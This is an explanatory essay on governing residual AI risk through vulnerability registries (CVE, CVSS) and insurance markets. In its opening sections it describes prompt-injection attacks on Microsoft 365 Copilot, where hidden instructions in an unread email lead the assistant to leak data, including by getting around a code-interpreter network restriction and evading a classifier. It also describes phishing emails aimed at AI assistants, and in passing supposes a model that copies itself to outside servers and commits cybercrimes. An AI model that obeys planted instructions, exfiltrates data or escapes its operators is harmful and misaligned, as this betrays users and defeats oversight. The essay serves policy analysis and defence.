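# Could a shared vulnerability registry and an insurance market govern residual AI risk?

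## What residual AI risk is, and how registries and insurance work

Residual AI risk is the risk that remains after an AI system's developer and the organisation deploying it have applied their safeguards. Language models carry some of it wherever they handle text from strangers, because nobody has found a way to make a model ignore every hostile instruction and still follow the legitimate ones. Software companies have similarly shipped programs with undiscovered faults for decades, and the industry manages those faults with a public registry of known vulnerabilities, severity scores and cyber insurance. Researchers, insurers and policymakers now ask whether the same institutions, or new ones modelled on them, could track and price the weaknesses of AI models.

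### A leak from an unread email

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that answers employees' questions using their company's mail, files and chats. On 3 December 2026, Cato AI Labs, a research group at the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three ways to make it leak that material. *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) calls them zero-click chains, meaning the victim doesn't have to click on anything.

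In all three attacks described in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026), an attacker sends an employee an email containing hidden instructions. The employee never opens it, but later asks Copilot an ordinary work question, and Copilot pulls the email into the text it is working from and follows the instructions. The attacks differ in how they send the data to the attacker. In the first, Copilot puts the data in the web address of an image, which Microsoft's Bing service fetches from the attacker's server. In the second, Copilot saves a document with a link that contains the data, and Microsoft's background processing later opens the link. In the third, Copilot runs code that sends the data straight to an outside server. Microsoft meant to cut Copilot's code interpreter off from the network, but the researchers got around the restriction.

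Microsoft closed all three exits between September and November 2026, but the weakness behind them is older. In June 2025 the same team, then at Aim Security, disclosed EchoLeak, an attack that also extracted data from Copilot with a single email. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, describe how it evaded the classifier Microsoft used to catch such messages. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (2025), noted that similar attacks had already turned up in a dozen products.

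They recur because a language model receives its user's question and the text of the email as one sequence of words, with no reliable marker of which words carry authority. Filters help, but an attacker can still get past them by trying repeatedly. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of which AI losses insurers say they cover, reports that such filters are about 95% accurate on known patterns. If a filter stops 95 in 100 attempts and the attempts are independent, an attacker who makes 20 has a 64% chance of getting at least one through (1 − 0.95²⁰).

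According to the same account, the only sure defence is to remove one of the three things the attack needs, which Willison calls the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. A company can do this, but an office assistant that cannot read incoming mail, or cannot see the company's files, is much less useful. The maker can therefore make these leaks rarer but cannot rule them out for a customer who wants all three capabilities.

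### Flaws, vulnerabilities and incidents

Manipulability is how readily inputs can steer a model against the intentions of its developer or user. It takes two main forms. In a jailbreak, the user gets the model to do something its safeguards should refuse, such as explaining how to make a poison. In a prompt injection, someone else hides instructions in material the model reads, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. The difference matters to insurers because a prompt injection often harms the company that deployed the assistant, which loses its own data or money, whereas a jailbreak more often harms an outsider, who may then sue.

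Criminals already use prompt injection. In October 2026 the security company Barracuda described a phishing campaign whose emails contained a conventional lure for the human reader and hidden instructions for the reader's AI assistant (Mascellino, 2026, *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails*). The instructions could make the assistant describe the message as legitimate or urgent when summarising the inbox. Another example was an invoice email with hidden instructions for the assistant to add a fake priority task to change a supplier's payment details. Barracuda recommended several layers of defence, including human approval for payments, and said that no single control would stop every variation. It did not say how widespread the campaign was.

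The terms flaw, incident and vulnerability have different meanings. Flaw is the broadest. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for a common reporting form, defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allow someone to violate a policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. A flaw can exist before anyone has been harmed. An incident is a real-world event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Vulnerability is a security term with a narrower meaning in practice. The programme that runs the software registry uses it only for weaknesses that an attacker can exploit to damage the confidentiality, integrity or availability of a product or its data.

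Copilot's trouble telling instructions from data is a flaw. Each of the three routes out of the inbox was a vulnerability, and each got its own registry entry. Cato knew of no exploitation by real attackers, so there was no known incident. A model that a user can talk into giving medical advice it should withhold also has a flaw, but it is much less clear that it has a vulnerability.

### From flaw to patch to policy

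The handling of the code-interpreter flaw shows how existing institutions work together. Cato reported its findings privately to Microsoft between 29 July and 20 August 2026, which gave the company time to prepare a fix before attackers learned of the flaw.

The code-interpreter flaw also received an identifier, CVE-2026-78501. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is the public list that gives each known software vulnerability one identifier, so that researchers, suppliers and customers can be sure they are discussing the same thing. CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) are organisations with permission to assign these identifiers within a stated scope. The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) give the first opportunity to assign an identifier to the CNA with the most appropriate scope, often the product's supplier. If the vulnerability is already public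 and that CNA declines, or does not answer within 72 hours, a body higher in the programme decides whether the vulnerability exists and, if it does, directs another CNA to assign the identifier.

Under the programme's rules, a CNA must not refuse an identifier solely because the technology is artificial intelligence, and it should assign one whether or not a fix is available. The second rule matters more for residual risk because it already allows the software registry, at least in principle, to list a weakness that nobody knows how to remove.

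Next comes the score. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) is a scale from 0 to 10 for the technical severity of a vulnerability, and this one scored 8.6. Other bodies add information that a security team can use to decide what to fix first:

- The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) adds severity scores and product data to CVE records.
- The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability in the next 30 days.
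- The US government's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue (KEV) lists those that attackers have in fact exploited.

Microsoft patched the flaw on 17 September, between 28 and 50 days after Cato's report. It applied the fix to its own servers, so customers had nothing to install.

A cyber insurance policy typically runs for a year, and at renewal the insurer decides again whether to cover the customer, on what terms and at what price. This decision is called underwriting. How fast a customer installs critical patches is a natural question for ordinary software, but it reveals little about a Copilot customer, because Microsoft patched everyone's copy. The insurer would learn more by asking what the assistant can read, whether outside mail reaches it, and how it can send data out. Leung and colleagues argue that underwriters should use that configuration to choose their customers and set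 conditions before trying to price it as a separate risk. They found no sign in insurers' public materials that current products price it directly.

### How insurance works

An insurer starts from the expected loss, which is frequency multiplied by severity. In an invented example, each of 1,000 firms has a 2% chance each year of a data leak that costs $500,000. The expected loss is 0.02 × $500,000, or $10,000 per firm per year. The premium, or the price of the policy, has to cover that loss plus the insurer's expenses, profit and a margin for error, so it might be $14,000.

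A firm will pay more than its expected loss for insurance because its actual loss will be either nothing or half a million dollars, rather than the average. An insurer that pools the 1,000 firms can expect about 20 leaks a year. If the leaks are independent, the number will fall between 12 and 28 in roughly 19 years out of 20, so claims will come to between $6 million and $14 million, against $14 million in premiums. As the pool grows, the swings shrink relative to total claims, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of firms. This depends on the leaks being independent. If one cause can hit every firm in the same week, adding more firms does not make the insurer's losses more predictable.

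The contract divides each loss between the firm and the insurer through a deductible, which the firm pays first, and a limit, which is the most the insurer will pay. With a deductible of $50,000, the insurer's expected payment per firm falls from $10,000 to $9,000. With a limit of $2 million, a firm that suffers a leak that costs $5 million pays $3 million of it.

The deductible also gives the firm a reason to stay careful. Insured parties have less incentive to take care because someone else bears the loss, a problem called moral hazard. A firm with generous cover might connect its assistant to every file it owns without worrying about the consequences. Insurers respond by setting deductibles, attaching conditions to the policy and charging lower premiums to firms that take precautions.

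Adverse selection occurs when riskier customers are more likely to buy insurance. Suppose that half of the 1,000 firms face a 1% chance of a leak and half a 3% chance, and that the firms know which group they are in but the insurer does not. The safer firms have an expected loss of only $5,000, so many will decline to pay $14,000. If only the riskier firms stay, the expected loss per policy rises to $15,000 and the insurer loses money at the $14,000 premium. It can raise the price, which drives out more of the safer firms, or it can find out which firms are riskier. Much of underwriting is an attempt to find this out, and a registry of weaknesses might help.

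Insurers also buy insurance, called reinsurance. The reinsurer takes on part of an insurer's losses, often those above an agreed amount, and spreads them across many insurers, countries and kinds of risk. Like ordinary insurance, reinsurance depends on the losses not all happening at once.

These mechanics explain why some risks are insurable and others are not. The classic statement is Berliner's, from 1982, and it has eight criteria. Leung and colleagues compress them into six:

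1. The loss is random, so that it comes as an accident to the policyholder.
2. The insurer can assess how probable the loss is and how severe.
3. Losses are independent of one another, so that pooling works.
4. The maximum possible loss has a bound.
5. The premium is one that the customer will pay and the insurer can live on.
6. The loss does not come from the policyholder's own intentional act, or from moral hazard.

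A drawback of the shorter, six-criterion list is that it lacks Berliner's separate criterion for information asymmetry, the source of adverse selection.

Leung and colleagues apply the list to particular AI risks. They judge that hallucination, in which a model states something false as fact, meets all six criteria. An assistant with the lethal trifecta meets the criteria of independence and bounded loss but only partly meets the other four. They highlight randomness, because whether such an assistant leaks depends on how its owner has configured it as well as on luck. The failure of a foundation model, a general model on which thousands of companies' products depend, violates independence, bounded loss and affordability outright.

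Saying that the trifecta meets the independence requirement seems too generous. Copilot's customers all relied on the same hosted service with the same vulnerabilities, so their losses would have been independent only as long as attackers targeted them one at a time.

### The question

Whether a shared vulnerability registry and an insurance market could govern residual AI risk depends first on whether model weaknesses can be registered. A CVE entry describes a specific flaw in a named product, usually one the supplier can fix. But a model's tendency to obey hidden instructions is spread through its behaviour and may remain after every patch, so it is unclear what an entry for it would describe or when anyone could close it.

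Scoring is a separate difficulty, because a technical severity score may be a poor guide to likely loss. Severity ratings can also disagree with each other. The Next Web reported that Microsoft rated SearchLeak, another Copilot flaw, as critical, while its CVSS score was 6.5 out of 10 because the victim had to click once. Insurers also need to know how often losses occur to set prices, and the public evidence on prompt injection so far consists largely of demonstrations and of campaigns whose size nobody has published. It is also unclear whether developers would have an incentive to report their own weaknesses, and whether insurance would make the firms that deploy their models more or less careful.

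A company can tolerate an AI assistant that can be manipulated, and an insurer can cover it, if the worst it can do is lose a limited amount of money. Pooling and reinsurance offer little protection against catastrophic failures, which hit most policyholders at once or cause more damage than any private insurer could pay for.

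## The case for a voluntary registry and insurance market

Supporters of market governance start from losses that an insurer can bear, such as a leaked customer file or a mistaken payment. They argue that whoever pays for these losses has a reason to find out how often they happen and how to prevent them. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) presents the fullest version of this argument. It sets out a plan for insuring AI agents, which are systems that take actions such as moving money or changing software with little human oversight. Cristian Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells this insurance.

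### Why an insurer would want fewer losses

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) gives several reasons to think that insurers have an interest in a safer world, even though people buy insurance because they fear losses. Once an insurer has sold a policy, every loss it prevents adds to its profit. Lower losses also allow lower premiums, which win customers from rivals and bring in buyers who could not afford cover before. A firm's willingness to take precautions also helps the insurer recognise a good customer.

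Insurers can act on these incentives before anyone is hurt. They can charge careless firms more, inspect their systems, refuse to cover the worst firms and pay for research into prevention. American car insurers developed crash tests long before the federal road safety agency did, and they lobbied for compulsory airbags. Auditors and consultants also sell assurance about AI systems, but they lose much less than an insurer if a system they approved later fails.

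Some of the evidence that this changes behaviour comes from a study of American drivers by Jin and Vasserman, which Trout cites. Safer drivers were more likely to accept monitoring in return for a possible discount, and those who accepted became 30% safer still. The offer therefore reduced both adverse selection and moral hazard. But a company that deploys someone else's model has less control than a driver. It can limit what an assistant reads and sends, but usually cannot retrain the model.

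On this view, companies will buy cover without a law requiring it. Trout and colleagues cite a survey by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, in which more than 90% of business leaders wanted insurance for generative AI and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Survey answers don't commit anyone to buy, so these figures are evidence of interest rather than sales. Customers and lenders can also make insurance a condition of doing business, which gives an insurer's safety requirements some force without a statute.

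Insurers can also revise their terms faster than a legislature can amend a law. They can change a one-year policy at each renewal, and AIUC updates its own safety standard every quarter. Trout and colleagues think this speed is essential because the length of tasks agents can complete unaided is doubling roughly every four months.

Lior's *Insuring AI* made a broader case for insurance some years earlier. Debate about harm from AI, such as a robotic security guard running over a toddler, had concentrated on which liability rules should apply. Lior argued that the policy response must also include insurance, because it can steer the behaviour of the companies involved and help bring AI into everyday commerce. But she lists moral hazard first among the disadvantages of insurance. According to Trout, insurance reduces harm only when the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that the cover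 encourages.

### From shared data to changed behaviour

Between the insurer's incentive and a safer AI system lies a chain of steps, each of which depends on the one before.

The case begins with shared data. Underwriters can learn what could go wrong from records of flaws, and what did go wrong and how much it cost from records of incidents. Trout and colleagues focus on incidents and near misses. Each entry in their proposed database would list the type of system, the underlying model, the harm, the estimated loss and any known root cause. Public databases rarely include the cost in dollars, so insurers would have to add their own claims records.

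Standards writers can turn those records into requirements. Without the data, they can only guess which precautions prevent losses. Shared records of flaws already inform some standards to a modest extent. AIUC's standard, AIUC-1, and one from the Cloud Security Alliance both draw on catalogues of weaknesses and defences from the organisations MITRE and OWASP.

An auditor needs a standard specific enough for a company to fail. Hadfield and Clark (2023) argue in *Regulatory Markets* that the international standard ISO 42001 is not specific enough. It requires a business to adopt an AI policy and objectives, assess impacts and keep records, but leaves the technical detail to the business. An audit against it can confirm that a company follows its own procedures, but can't show how many prompt injections succeed. Trout and colleagues prefer standards that measure performance, which they compare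 to measuring a car's braking distance instead of checking that it has brakes.

Audit results let an insurer identify safer firms and charge them less, which limits adverse selection.

The price difference must also be large enough to change what a firm does. Trout and colleagues report discounts of up to 25% for well-defended customers in cyber insurance, and differences of up to about 40% between nuclear plants. On the $14,000 premium in the earlier invented example, a 25% discount is worth $3,500 a year. A company that would lose more than that by cutting its assistant off from incoming mail may well keep the connection and pay the full price. For a precaution that expensive, the insurer would probably have to refuse cover or make the precaution a condition of the policy.

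Claims feed back into the data, provided that somebody can establish what happened. Suppose a policy excludes errors that originate in the underlying model. After a loss, the insurer has to work out whether the error came from the model or the customer's own software. That may mean running the same prompts on the bare model and checking which documents the assistant retrieved. If no standard required the customer to keep logs, the insurer may be unable to do this, and the incident enters the database with no known cause.

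### The eight-part plan

Trout and colleagues divide the work into eight components, including the steps above, clearer contracts, and research into losses that affect many customers at once.

| Component | Main proposal |
|---|---|
| Incident data | Insurers pool claims and customers' reports in one database with common categories |
| Accumulation risk | Risk modellers estimate losses from shared causes, such as a fault at a major model provider |
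| Standards | Insurers reward customers that meet detailed, frequently revised requirements |
| Contract design | Industry bodies publish common definitions and exclusions for AI losses |
| Risk selection | Underwriters test systems as well as sending questionnaires |
| Pricing | Insurers use test results and the volume of AI use to supplement past losses |
| Monitoring | Insurers keep testing during the policy and help customers fix problems |
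| Incident response and claims | Specialists contain a failure, find its cause and report it |

They claim that with this infrastructure, "coverage towers" in the billions of dollars are achievable by 2030. A tower is a stack of policies, usually from several insurers, that together cover one company. The highest limit they report for current AI policies is $50 million, so a $1 billion tower would provide 20 times as much coverage. The claim depends on the industry working together, and they say only the industry's leaders know whether they are willing to do that.

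The 37 listed authors include staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the broker Aon, OpenAI and Anthropic, although being listed does not imply agreement with every claim. Four work for AIUC, whose standard is one of the four the authors compare, and the authors disclose this conflict of interest. The lead author's employer would gain from the market he predicts, though this does not make the argument wrong.

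According to the proposal itself, several components are public goods. Everyone benefits from pooled incident data or research into shared failures, including insurers that did not help pay for them. An insurer with the only good data on a new risk can also price that risk when its rivals cannot, so it has a reason to keep the data private. Competition therefore discourages insurers from pooling claims data, even though American antitrust law does not prevent it. The system is also hard to start because its components depend on each other. Good standards must draw on claims data, which is not useful without the logs that those standards would require.

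Trout and colleagues reply that private data about AI goes out of date within months, so hoarding it brings little advantage. They add that much of it, such as how often a model hallucinates, is of no use to attackers. The second argument is more convincing for hallucination than for prompt injection. A detailed record of how a message got past a filter helps attackers until somebody fixes the weakness, and some weaknesses have no known fix.

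They also concede that voluntary reporting has limits. Developers are unlikely to volunteer near misses that could damage their reputations, and there is evidence that insurers have sometimes helped customers hide damaging information to protect them from lawsuits. They therefore want governments to require developers to disclose severe incidents. Their plan is mainly for companies that build on or deploy other firms' models. Trout argues that insurance against catastrophes would probably have to be compulsory for developers of the most advanced models.

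Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some of it without mentioning AI, and explicit AI coverage will grow as cyber insurance did. Trout and colleagues see the history of cyber insurance as a warning, because insurers didn't share their data with each other and most losses remained uninsured. Both could be right, because a market can grow for years without insurers collecting the evidence that would make their customers safer.

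### Two precedents and a faster technology

Insurers have cooperated on new hazards before. In 1894, as Trout and colleagues recount, property insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in response to electrical fires. UL wrote safety standards, tested products and certified those that passed. No law required its mark, but the mark became a practical test of whether a product was insurable, and retailers and wholesale buyers came to rely on it. Electrical codes later required certification by UL or a similar body for some products.

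A more recent case began in 1995, when UL investigated arc-fault circuit interrupters, which cut the power when they detect dangerous sparking. UL introduced a standard in late 1996, and the US electrical code began requiring the devices in 1999, about four years after the investigation. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from more than 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, though these totals do not show how much of the fall the devices caused.

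The Closed Claims Project applied the same cooperation to data. After malpractice premiums rose in the 1970s, insurers and the American Society of Anesthesiologists began to pool confidential claims, analyse what had gone wrong and recommend better practices. Insurers cut premiums by 15% to 25% for anaesthetists who adopted the practices. Between the 1970s and the 1990s, the death rate among patients fell from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000, and the share of claims involving death or permanent brain damage fell from 56% to 32%. Trout and colleagues say that the project and similar efforts by insurers are widely seen as a major cause. However, comparing the two decades cannot separate the effect of these efforts from that of other improvements in medicine.

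Both hazards stayed the same long enough to study. The human body reacts to a lack of oxygen as it did in 1975, so an old anaesthesia claim is still good evidence, but an old AI claim may concern a model that nobody uses any more. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that claims data can take a year or more to reach underwriters and standard-setters, by which time many of its lessons will be out of date. At the rate they give for agents' tasks, there would be 12 doublings in the four years between UL's investigation and the electrical code.

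A certified appliance also changes little after it leaves the factory, but a supplier can change a hosted model overnight. In 2025 OpenAI made its GPT-4o model more flattering and withdrew the change a week later. A quarterly audit could have missed the change entirely. Unlike faulty wiring, attackers can read a standard and look for ways around it.

Trout and colleagues would test the current system repeatedly instead of relying on past losses. They point out that nuclear insurers estimated the rate of serious incidents at 1 in 400 reactor-years from very little data. That proved to be the right order of magnitude, while a government report of the time put the rate at 1 in 20,000. But those insurers were inspecting plants that changed slowly. Trout and colleagues also see AI's speed as an advantage, because developers can learn from a product's use in about eight months, compared with about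 ten years for cars.

That advantage depends on lessons carrying over from one version to the next, and some do. The weakness behind EchoLeak in 2025 was still exposing Copilot's data in 2026. Trout and colleagues cite a "rule of two" as good practice. It bars an agent from combining all three parts of Willison's lethal trifecta, and it treats making important internal changes the same as sending data out. A rule like this could stay useful for years, as a wiring rule does, even if a model's test scores go out of date within months. The UL approach therefore looks easier to apply to how companies connect and restrict their assistants than to how well a particular model resists attack.

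### Private regulators and public goals

Insurance is only one way to use markets to govern AI. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) describes a range of policies from complete self-governance to government mandates with penalties. Two proposals within that range would have private bodies oversee AI companies under government supervision.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to set the outcomes that regulation must achieve, such as a maximum rate of fraudulent transactions or a reasonably low accident rate for self-driving cars. Governments would license private regulators to achieve these outcomes and require companies to buy a regulator's services. The regulators would compete with each other and develop their own methods. One overseeing banks, for example, might build software to sample their transactions automatically. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), an early version of the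 proposal, distinguishes it from self-regulation because the government, not the regulated company, chooses the outcomes.

Hadfield and Clark want governments to choose because many decisions about AI are political. Everyone agrees that riverboat boilers should not explode, so engineers can be trusted to write the standard. But people disagree about what makes a hiring algorithm fair, and they do not want industry committees to settle it. An insurance market would not settle it either, because insurers pay for losses that somebody can claim. Trout and colleagues set aside diffuse social harms because nobody can sue over them. Regulatory markets could cover such harms, but they are not voluntary, and the government would still need a way to measure the outcome, which would be hard for prompt injections that nobody notices.

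*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary scheme in which private bodies authorised by government would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. Certified developers would be protected from lawsuits over harm that customers cause by misusing their models. Ball doubts that lawsuits are a good way to police such misuse. Only about half of the compensation awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims. By the 1980s, uncertainty about liability had also left vaccine makers, day-care providers and local governments unable to afford insurance or, in some cases, to get it at all. Ball also expects AI to become a basic technology like the telephone, and victims of telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company.

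Ball's protection could weaken the case for insurance. A user who jailbreaks a model is misusing it, so a certified developer would be shielded from many claims over the resulting harm, and its insurer would have less reason to care how easily the model can be jailbroken. The certifying body would have to push developers to prevent jailbreaks instead. Trout and colleagues warn against replacing liability insurance with blanket immunity for certified developers. Ball's protection is narrower because it covers only misuse by customers, but that includes most jailbreaks. The insurance crisis he describes is also a problem for supporters of insurance, because insurers cannot price liability that courts apply unpredictably. A liability insurance market for jailbreaks would need developers to remain liable for at least some of the harm, under rules stable enough for insurers to estimate the cost.

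## The case for legal duties or compulsory insurance instead

Two groups of critics doubt that a voluntary insurance market will make AI companies more careful. One expects insurers to collect premiums without improving safety, and wants governments to impose duties on the companies directly. The other thinks the law must require developers to buy a specific kind of insurance that the market does not supply today.

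### Why insurers may not make firms safer

In October 2012 the US Department of Homeland Security met with experts to discuss how to help the cyber insurance market grow. Officials hoped insurers would learn from claims which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that adopted them. They also expected insurers to move faster than regulators, because policies are renewed every year. Supporters of AI insurance now make much the same case, which is why Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) recount this history in *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*. They judge that the cyber market grew but did little to make its customers more secure.

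*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) reports that many cyber insurers still rely on questionnaires, partly because of competition. An insurer could send engineers to test a customer's systems, but customers and their brokers want a quick application and can go to a rival that asks for less. A company can truthfully answer on a questionnaire that it uses multi-factor authentication, even if it forgot to turn it on for some old accounts. Because the answers reveal so little, insurers mostly set premiums by revenue and industry. Two firms of the same size in the same industry then pay about the same, however different their defences, and neither saves much by improving them.

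Competition also discourages insurers from helping their customers reduce risk, a point Trout credits to Schwarcz and another insurance scholar, Kenneth Abraham. Suppose an insurer spends $6,000 on restricting what a customer's AI assistant can read, which cuts the customer's expected loss from $10,000 to $6,000 a year. The work would pay for itself in 18 months, but the policy lasts only 12. At renewal, a rival that spent nothing can offer a lower premium because the risk has fallen, and the first insurer has to match it or lose the customer.

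After a breach, a cyber insurer often supplies a lawyer to oversee the investigation. The lawyer may not want a written record of which safeguards were missing, because the victims could obtain it and use it in court. As a result, even the insurer's claims files often don't show what would have prevented the loss. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers encourage or require a structured forensic report before they settle a major claim. That would help, but the policyholder would have to write down evidence against itself, so the proposal will probably meet resistance unless the law protects such reports.

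Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers facing these obstacles tend to reduce their customers' liability rather than their risk. Insurers may bring in lawyers early or require symbolic safeguards that are useful mainly in court. For example, a company that deploys an assistant might adopt an AI policy, appoint a committee and add a disclaimer without changing what the assistant can read or send.

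Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be worse for AI. A victim may never learn that a model was involved in an attack, and the public record consists largely of failures that companies could not hide. There is also little evidence about which safeguards work. Schwarcz and Wolff cite an IBM study in which 13% of companies had suffered a breach of an AI model or application, and 97% of those companies lacked access controls for their AI systems. The study's figure does not show how many of the companies without a breach also lacked access controls, so it cannot establish how much the controls would help, although an insurer could easily ask about them.

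Their argument does not extend to every AI risk. Crashes of self-driving cars are visible and fairly frequent, and Schwarcz and Wolff think insurers may be able to model them well. Prompt injection is much harder to model because the victim may not notice it, the attacker adapts, and the customer's exposure depends on configuration details that a questionnaire can easily miss.

Insurers can also respond to a risk they do not understand by refusing to cover it. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a news report that US state insurance commissioners had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage from corporate policies. CSIS calls this regulating by withdrawal. An exclusion may stop a cautious company from using AI, but it gives no guidance on safe use to a company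 that goes ahead anyway.

Schwarcz and Wolff instead want governments to require companies to report harms and carry out audits and tests. They admit that regulators know little more than insurers about which safeguards work, but a regulator can compel a company to report and doesn't lose business by asking difficult questions. They also warn against waiting. Ten years passed between the 2012 meeting and the federal law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, and in October 2025 that reporting had still not begun.

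### When insurance could reduce harm

Trout agrees that insurers often fail to make their customers safer, but thinks their failures follow a pattern that lawmakers can use. He judges insurance by whether it has what he calls a net regulatory effect, which means that, after allowing for moral hazard, it brings companies closer to the right level of care than they would be without insurance.

Suppose a developer ought to spend $100 million a year on safety, because beyond that point another dollar of precaution would prevent less than a dollar of harm. Competition has cut its actual spending to $60 million. The developer buys insurance, feels less exposed and cuts its spending to $45 million. Its insurer then requires tests and safeguards that raise spending to $75 million. Insurance has had a net regulatory effect, because the developer now spends $15 million more on safety than it did before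 it was insured.

If the insurer's demands had raised spending only to $55 million, the company would still have been less careful than without a policy. The insurer would have reversed only part of the drop in spending that its own cover caused. Sceptics think this usually happens when insurers claim to have made their customers safer.

The example also shows why Trout begins by looking for distortions, meaning whatever pushes care away from the right level in the first place. If the developer had already been spending $100 million, an insurer could not have improved on it. His list of possible distortions includes:

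- assets too small to pay for the harm a company might cause
- competition that rewards speed, or lets rivals copy safety research they did not pay for
- damage to a whole industry's reputation from one member's accident
- the expectation of a government bailout
- overconfidence among founders and managers.

Trout finds several of these distortions at frontier AI developers, the companies that build the most advanced models. They are racing for market share, many are young companies with optimistic founders, and an AI equivalent of the Three Mile Island nuclear accident would hurt all of them. He expects the distortions to matter most for catastrophes whose victims are not customers and so cannot punish the developer by buying from someone else. One of his examples is a model that copies itself to outside servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it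 down.

He sees much less for an insurer to correct in small accidents that harm customers, because a company with an unsafe product already risks losing sales. He cites studies of pollution insurance that fit this pattern. Insurance for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made firms less careful, while insurance for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have made them more careful.

This is a problem for the voluntary market, which would start with bounded losses such as a leaked customer file. When an assistant like Copilot leaks data, the victim is usually a customer of the assistant's maker. Trout also finds that insurers struggle to reduce losses caused by criminals, who change their methods and may prefer insured targets, as kidnappers may prefer victims with ransom insurance. Jailbreaks and prompt injections are often deliberate attacks like these. Insuring against them could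 still be worthwhile because it would compensate victims and help companies adopt AI, but by Trout's reasoning it is one of the less promising ways to reduce harm.

### Developers that cannot pay

A company is judgment-proof when it could not pay the damages it might owe, so the threat of a lawsuit deters it less than it should. Suppose a developer has $20 billion in assets and has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $20 billion, so its expected loss is $20 million a year. A precaution that costs $100 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. It would reduce the developer's expected loss by only $10 million, so a developer that cared only about money would not take it.

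Gabriel Weil, a law professor whose work Trout discusses, treats this as the main distortion in the AI industry. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* considers an AI system that kills a million people. Compensation on that scale would bankrupt the developer and exhaust any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to prevent even greater harm. The essay proposes punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation. In principle, a court could award them in a smaller case, while the developer can still pay, to penalize it for having risked a much worse outcome.

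Trout expected to agree with Weil about judgment-proofness but found that he did not. He checked which companies could pay a liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that insurers could cover for one firm. On 2025 figures, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta could pay it, while many start-ups plausibly could not. The largest start-ups have grown much richer since, which strengthens his conclusion that judgment-proofness is not the main problem at this level of loss.

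The disagreement is partly about the size of the disaster. Several developers could survive a $20 billion judgment, but none could pay damages for a million deaths. Compulsory insurance changes incentives most for small developers. If a company with $200 million in assets has to carry $2 billion of cover, its premium will reflect possible losses of up to ten times what it could pay itself. The same policy would do little to make a company with hundreds of billions of dollars account for the cost of a trillion-dollar catastrophe.

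All of this assumes that the developer could be held liable. A California policy group suggested in a 2025 draft report that insurance alone would make AI companies bear the costs they impose on others. The Institute for Law & AI's *Liability and Insurance Comments* (2025) called this incorrect, arguing that insurance probably will not work without liability. A developer that isn't liable for harm has no reason to insure against it. If the law makes it buy a policy anyway, the insurer will face few claims and so have little reason to help prevent harm.

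### Two ways to make insurance compulsory

Trout compares two possible insurance mandates for AI and thinks the more obvious one would achieve almost nothing.

| | Broad, shallow mandate | Narrow, deep mandate |
|---|---|---|
| Who must buy | Many developers and deployers | A few developers of the most advanced models |
| Losses covered | Many kinds, including small and frequent ones | Named catastrophes only |
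| Minimum cover | About $100 million | $2 billion or more |
| Exclusions | Insurers may write many | None for infrastructure failure, for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm, or for widespread failures of AI agents |
| Who may insure | Almost any insurer, including the buyer's own subsidiary | Only insurers with high financial ratings, and no pure captives |

Under the broad mandate, several insurers would probably compete for the business. Many would set prices without studying the risk closely and wait to learn about it from claims. They would spread their attention over thousands of small policies and exclude catastrophes wherever the law allowed.

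The largest developers would avoid the market by using pure captives, which are subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. A captive technically meets the legal requirement, but the premium stays within the group and the people setting it answer to the parent. If the parent is too optimistic about its models, those people are unlikely to correct it.

The narrow mandate would force insurers to study the worst risks in advance, because an insurer with $2 billion at stake cannot wait for the first claim. Trout doubts that the market would supply this cover unaided. Insurers told him that a few of them might offer several hundred million dollars in cover, at an annual price of 6% to 10% of the limit, compared with 0.05% to 0.5% for typical cyber insurance. He expects supply to fail above $500 million.

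Trout would therefore have lawmakers encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurance company owned by its policyholders, as nuclear operators did. Members would receive any surplus and could lend the mutual engineers who understand the models. If developers refused, the government could compel insurers to provide the cover through a joint underwriting association, probably at a higher price. Either body would be close to a monopoly, so it would not lose the benefit of its safety research to a rival when policies came up for renewal. Trout notes that even sceptics of regulation by insurance accept that specialist insurers can be good at reducing losses.

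Compulsory mutual insurance addresses the objection about competition better than the voluntary plan does, but it creates other problems. A mutual with only a handful of members can barely pool risk. If five developers each bought $2 billion of cover for an annual premium of 10% of the limit, together they would pay $1 billion a year, and one full claim would use up two years of premiums. The mutual would need a large reserve or extensive reinsurance. Its inspectors would also need access to models that its members are trying to keep secret from each other.

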